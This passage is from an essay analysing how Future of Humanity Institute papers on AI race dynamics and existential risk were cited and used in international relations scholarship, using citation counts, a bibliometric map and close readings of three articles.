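Crossref listed 85 citations for the race model's journal article in April 2026. Publishers register articles with Crossref and usually deposit the reference lists too. Crossref counts a citation when it can match an entry in one of those lists to the cited article. The index covers every discipline but misses citations in blog posts, many reports and other works not registered with Crossref. It also treats different versions of a paper as separate works, so the 85 excludes citations of the 2013 technical report.

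EconPapers, a website for economists, listed 14 citations for Bostrom's openness paper in March 2025 and 14 for his vulnerable world paper in July 2025. The site draws on RePEc, a shared catalogue of research in economics and some neighbouring subjects, and lists a citation only if RePEc has both the citing work and its reference list.

EconPapers has a page for the article by Emery-Xu and colleagues but doesn't list the article's references, so it can't count any of the article's citations, including the one to the race model. The index therefore misses the clearest case of a core IR journal building on FHI's work.

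Maas's 2019 article *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, published in *Contemporary Security Policy*, has 58 citations in Scopus, according to a University of Copenhagen web page. Scopus is a commercial database run by the publisher Elsevier that covers a selected set of journals, books and conference papers across all disciplines.

| Paper | Citations | Index | Date of record |
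|---|---|---|---|
| Race model, *AI and Society* | 85 | Crossref | April 2026 |
| Openness, *Global Policy* | 14 | EconPapers | 19 March 2025 |
| Vulnerable world, *Global Policy* | 14 | EconPapers | 26 July 2025 |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Journal of Conflict Resolution* | None listed | EconPapers | 19 March 2025 |
| Maas, *Contemporary Security Policy* | 58 | Scopus | Undated |

Ranking the papers by these numbers would be a mistake, because the race model's 85 comes from an index of all subjects and the two 14s from an index of mainly one. Even the two 14s need adjusting for age. Counting from print publication, the openness paper gained about 1.8 citations a year and the vulnerable world paper about 2.5. This order is mildly surprising, since the openness paper relies on the economics of innovation and the other is largely about catastrophe, but at these rates one author who cites a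 paper often could reverse it.

None of the citation counts separates IR from other fields, so it is unclear how many of the race model's 85 citations come from IR journals, beyond the one already described.

### A map of existential risk research

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) provide the closest thing to a breakdown by field in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for every document that mentions "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437 and kept 1,105 after removing irrelevant and unconnected ones. Output grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

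The documents were grouped by bibliographic coupling, which treats two works as similar if they cite the same things. A shared reference counts for less when many other documents cite it. Suppose 200 documents cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and only four cite a certain article on the security dilemma. Two papers that both cite the book gain 1/200 of a point of similarity, while two that both cite the article gain 1/4, fifty times as much. Citing *Superintelligence* therefore has very little effect on which group a paper is placed in.

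The method produced ten clusters. The race model is in the artificial intelligence cluster, alongside work on AI ethics, military AI and the moral status of digital minds. Bostrom's 2013 article from *Global Policy* is in a cluster of foundational texts. Another cluster covers governance, but it is mostly about concepts, models and geoengineering, and its share of the literature has shrunk since 2010. IR has no cluster. Jehn and colleagues were struck that nuclear war has none either, although scholars have studied it for about as long as climate change.

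The search probably explains part of that gap, because a deterrence theorist can write about the destruction of whole countries for decades without using the phrase "existential risk". Jehn and colleagues also dropped documents that shared only one reference with the rest, which would have removed an IR article whose only link to this literature was a citation of *Superintelligence*. The map is therefore a poor guide to who reads existential risk research outside the field, though it is good at showing what researchers within the field read.

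Jehn and colleagues' dataset confirms that the journals discussed here stayed important. *AI and Society* and *Futures* are its two most common outlets, though *AI and Society* owes its place to just two clusters, on artificial intelligence and on reasoning about risk. Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field has no journal covering its full breadth, and recommend new conferences and perhaps new journals. They also want closer ties with neighbouring disciplines and with policy. These two aims could conflict, since a researcher who can publish in a journal of existential risk has less reason to satisfy referees in political science.

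A few authors write much of the literature on foundations and on food security, so some citations there are these authors citing themselves or one another. Authorship is more spread out in the other clusters. If the people who cite the race model are similarly spread out, its 85 citations represent a wider readership than 85 citations of a foundational text would.

### Three sets of notes

Three articles show three ways IR and security scholars have used FHI's work. In the earliest, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), University of Pennsylvania political scientist Michael Horowitz asked how AI would affect military power. The article appeared in the *Texas National Security Review*, a journal for scholars and officials.

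Horowitz places AI on a scale from narrow programs, such as the Go-playing AlphaGo, to superintelligence. He cites Bostrom's 2014 book once, on the danger that a superintelligent AI might take over the world and eliminate humans as an unintended result of its programming. The rest of the article covers narrow AI, because narrow systems were the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades and because experts disagreed about whether an AI that outpaced people was fairly near or hundreds of years away.

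The notes on either side of the Bostrom citation show that Horowitz knew other FHI work besides the book. He takes the term "transformative AI", for systems between the two ends of the scale, from slides by FHI's Allan Dafoe. Part of his case for leaving out superintelligence is that experts disagreed, for which he cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace and co-written by Dafoe and Owain Evans, also of FHI. But the first 77 of his roughly 130 endnotes, which cover his definitions and most of his theory, cite none of FHI's journal articles. Eight of those 77 notes cite his own book on how military innovations spread.

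The omission is interesting because Horowitz was also studying how long a leader in AI could stay ahead, a question the openness paper had addressed a year earlier. He argues that if the private sector drives progress and armies can adapt civilian algorithms, the technology will spread quickly and the first mover will gain little. He expects the lead to last longer if the most useful military systems come out of defence laboratories, or if computing costs shut out all but the richest countries. He cites research on business strategy for the theory of first-mover advantage.

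Horowitz also makes an argument that bears on decisive strategic advantage, though he doesn't apply it to Bostrom. He says that inventing a technology first is often worth less than reorganising a military to use it well, and that successful militaries find this hardest because they see no need to change. For example, the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, while the Japanese and American navies changed naval warfare by using carriers as floating airfields. Bostrom could answer that a superintelligence would do the reorganising itself. That debate would have been useful in an IR journal. Horowitz could have raised it in response to *Superintelligence*, but he had no need to in an article about narrow AI.

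The second article, *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz 2025), is more recent and closer to the centre of the discipline. It was published in the *Review of International Studies* and explains why states regulate new technologies badly. At first nobody knows what a technology will do, and a few states hold most of the capacity to develop it, so states can't agree on strong rules. Later they know more, but industries and institutions have grown up around the technology and the early rules. States then make the rules more binding without changing much of their substance. The article's examples are nuclear power and synthetic biology.

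The article cites Bostrom once in its 134 notes, again for *Superintelligence*, in a list with works on nanotechnology, cyberwar, crowded orbits and the governance of AI. Its argument does not depend on the citation. Rabitz also cites two articles from *Global Policy*, including one on autonomous weapons from the third issue of 2019, but does not cite the vulnerable world paper, which appeared in the fourth.

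That paper would have been relevant, because Bostrom wanted governments to build strong global controls before a dangerous technology arrives, which is when Rabitz expects cooperation to be hardest. Rabitz's theory therefore gives a better-developed reason to think Bostrom's remedy would fail than most of the published criticism does. Rabitz's source on a world state is Alexander Wendt's 2003 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, which argues that one is inevitable. The notes also cite James Fearon's 1995 article on war, which covers the problem of states that can't trust a bargain. IR had its own literature on most of the problems Bostrom raised, so an IR scholar could write about them without citing him.

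The third is the article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, which builds directly on the race model.

| Article | FHI journal papers cited | 2014 book cited | Use | Link to FHI or GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, *Texas National Security Review*, 2018 | None in notes 1 to 77 | Yes | Sets superintelligence aside | None at the time |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024 | Race model | No | Builds on the model | Trager is at GovAI |
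| Rabitz, *Review of International Studies*, 2025 | None | Yes | Mentions it in a list | None known |

Three articles are a very small sample, and the third was included only because it was already known to draw on FHI's work. That leaves two that might or might not have cited FHI's journal papers. If a quarter of all IR articles on emerging technology cited at least one of those papers, two picked at random would both lack such a citation 56 per cent of the time. The papers may therefore have had a modest readership in IR, but finding no citation in either article would be unlikely if most such articles cited them.

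The comparison also leaves out some obvious candidates: Maas's arms control article, Nathan Sears's 2021 article on existential threats, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's 2022 article in *International Security* on prediction and judgement in war, and Horowitz's return to the subject in 2026. Including any of these could change the result, especially Sears's article, because its subject is so close to Bostrom's.

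### Inside and outside the circle

In the table, the authors who built on an FHI journal paper had a colleague at GovAI, and the two without such a link cited only the book. With so few cases this could be chance, but it is what we would expect if people learned of the papers mainly through personal contact. Trager, for example, could have heard about the race model from a colleague without coming across it in *AI and Society*. People without a GovAI link have also built on the model, including Roussel and colleagues and the economists Fudenberg and Koh, but their field is game theory.

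It is hard to say exactly who belonged to the circle. Maas held a research affiliation with GovAI when he wrote his arms control article, and he thanks two other GovAI researchers, Peter Cihon and Jade Leung, and the participants in a 2016 Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk. Yet the article is conventional security studies. Maas draws lessons for governments about military AI from the control of nuclear weapons. He argues that norms can slow the spread of weapons, that organised groups of experts can start arms control, and that many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents whatever governments promise about human control. The article's 58 citations show that someone from the circle could find readers for a paper on AI arms races if it dealt with military AI that states were already seeking to deploy.

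Jeffrey Ding, who had worked at FHI, is a similar case. Rabitz cites Ding's 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, on how general-purpose technologies shift economic power, as part of the main IR literature on technology. Ding's article with Dafoe on strategic assets had already appeared in a security journal. FHI's presence in IR looks larger if one counts people instead of cited papers. Horowitz, an outsider in 2018, co-authored a survey of machine learning researchers with Dafoe and several GovAI researchers in 2021.

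Sears completed his doctorate in political science at the University of Toronto in October 2022 and died soon afterwards. In a *Global Policy* editorial about him, Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) describe his work as using IR theory to explain why great powers do or don't cooperate against threats from nuclear war to unaligned AI. He had no post at FHI, and his contacts were at Cambridge. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, a member of CSER recalls meeting him in 2019 and planning two panels with him, one for the International Studies Association's conference in Honolulu. He was also due to visit the centre. The panels and the visit were set for March 2020, but the pandemic prevented them.

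Sears's *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), published in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, makes an argument close to the vulnerable world hypothesis. Sears argues that human-made threats to civilisation have changed the material conditions of politics, but states still rely on armies, the balance of power and the idea of national security, none of which can protect a country from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Sears concludes that security should mean the survival of humanity.

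Sears reaches this conclusion through what he calls historical security materialism, which explains political institutions by the destructive technology of their time. The approach has its own history in IR, especially in Daniel Deudney's work. Sears could have reached much the same conclusion if Bostrom had never written for *Global Policy*, so the similarity between their arguments doesn't establish whether Bostrom influenced him.

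### One citation, many meanings

Citation indexes count every citation equally, but later works cited these papers for different purposes. Horowitz cited Bostrom to mark the limits of his subject, while Rabitz cited him to fill out a list. The law article *Unbundling AI Openness* cites the openness paper as background to a debate that had since moved to courts and boardrooms. Emery-Xu and colleagues used the race model as the framework for their own.

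Hobson and Corry cite the vulnerable world paper to criticise it. Hobson listed CSER as his affiliation, so even citations from within existential risk research can be critical. Critical citations are still evidence of influence, arguably better evidence than a place in a list, because critics have to read a paper before they can criticise it at length.

Citation counts miss influence that passes through an intermediate work. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a descendant of it has reached an IR theory journal through *Global Policy*. According to Lecavalier and Stiles, Sears's 2020 article "Existential security" remained the most cited publication in *Global Policy: Next Generation*, the journal's strand for early-career researchers. Lewis-Jones's "Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security" (2025), in the *Journal of International Political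 Theory*, adopts Sears's focus on protecting humankind as its main theoretical approach and calls it an emerging framework in security studies. The notes give the credit to Sears, which is partly fair because he put the idea into terms that IR scholars use.

Sometimes the credit disappears altogether, as it did when Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped their draft's citation of *Superintelligence* but kept the idea it supported.

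### Influence by other routes

Oxford had a financial reason to claim as much influence for FHI as it could. British universities receive some of their public funding based on a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework, which scores them partly on case studies of how their research has affected the world outside universities. For the 2021 round, Oxford's philosophy faculty submitted *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a five-page case study on FHI.

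It names six works as the underlying research. The openness paper is the only article from an interdisciplinary journal. The others are the book *Superintelligence*, the chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, a conference paper on the windfall clause, a report on the malicious use of AI, and a technical paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. The list includes neither the race model nor the vulnerable world paper.

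The evidence of impact rests mostly on the book, which had sold over 250,000 copies and appeared in 31 languages. Bostrom's TED talk about it had been viewed 4.8 million times on TED's site. FHI researchers also gave evidence to Parliament. After Owen Cotton-Barratt testified in 2016, a House of Commons committee recommended a standing commission on AI. After Bostrom testified in October 2017, a House of Lords committee wanted applicants for AI research grants to show awareness of how their work might be misused. An all-party group quoted Dafoe on the need for both national and international policy. The openness paper is mentioned only once outside the list of works, as further reading on international race dynamics, and Oxford attributes no policy change to it.

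A case study of this kind is advocacy, and claims that testimony "informed" a recommendation are easy to make and hard to check. But this bias makes the omission more informative. If the faculty had known of an official who acted on one of the *Global Policy* articles by 2020, it would have had reason to include that in the case study.

Funding was another possible route. The University of Oxford reports that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI, and that its chief executive named *Superintelligence* among the things that had convinced him the risk was important. Open Philanthropy later helped to fund the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* article. FHI's ideas may therefore have reached a core IR journal both through a model in *AI and Society* and through a book that helped persuade a funder, though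 only the first route appears in the article's references.

By the mid-2020s, IR scholars had begun discussing a very high-stakes AI race in their own policy publications. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects short papers by specialists in AI, IR and national security. The contributors disagree about whether the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the race to build it is more dangerous. They also disagree about whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors the power to cause destruction. These two possibilities match two of Bostrom's types of vulnerability, the safe first strike and easy mass destruction. The contributors think ordinary arms control is poorly suited to the problem, and one alternative they propose is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian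 uses.

Horowitz was associate director of Perry World House, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, when he set superintelligence aside in 2018. Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), which introduces his new article on AI and strategic stability, lists him as the institute's director. Since 2018, the institute has commissioned papers on superintelligence.

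Some of this may be FHI's ideas arriving late, but scholars had other places to learn about an AI race. Horowitz opened his 2018 article with Putin's remark about AI and world rule, followed by warnings from Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. When he described governments racing each other, he cited *Wired*, CNN and the *Wall Street Journal*. By then China had published its plan to lead the world in AI, and Russia was developing robotic weapons. An IR scholar who read the news in 2017 would have met the idea of an AI race without reading *AI and Society*. The claim that rivals might build something dangerous to themselves was much rarer in the press, so it is a better marker of FHI's influence than the word "race".
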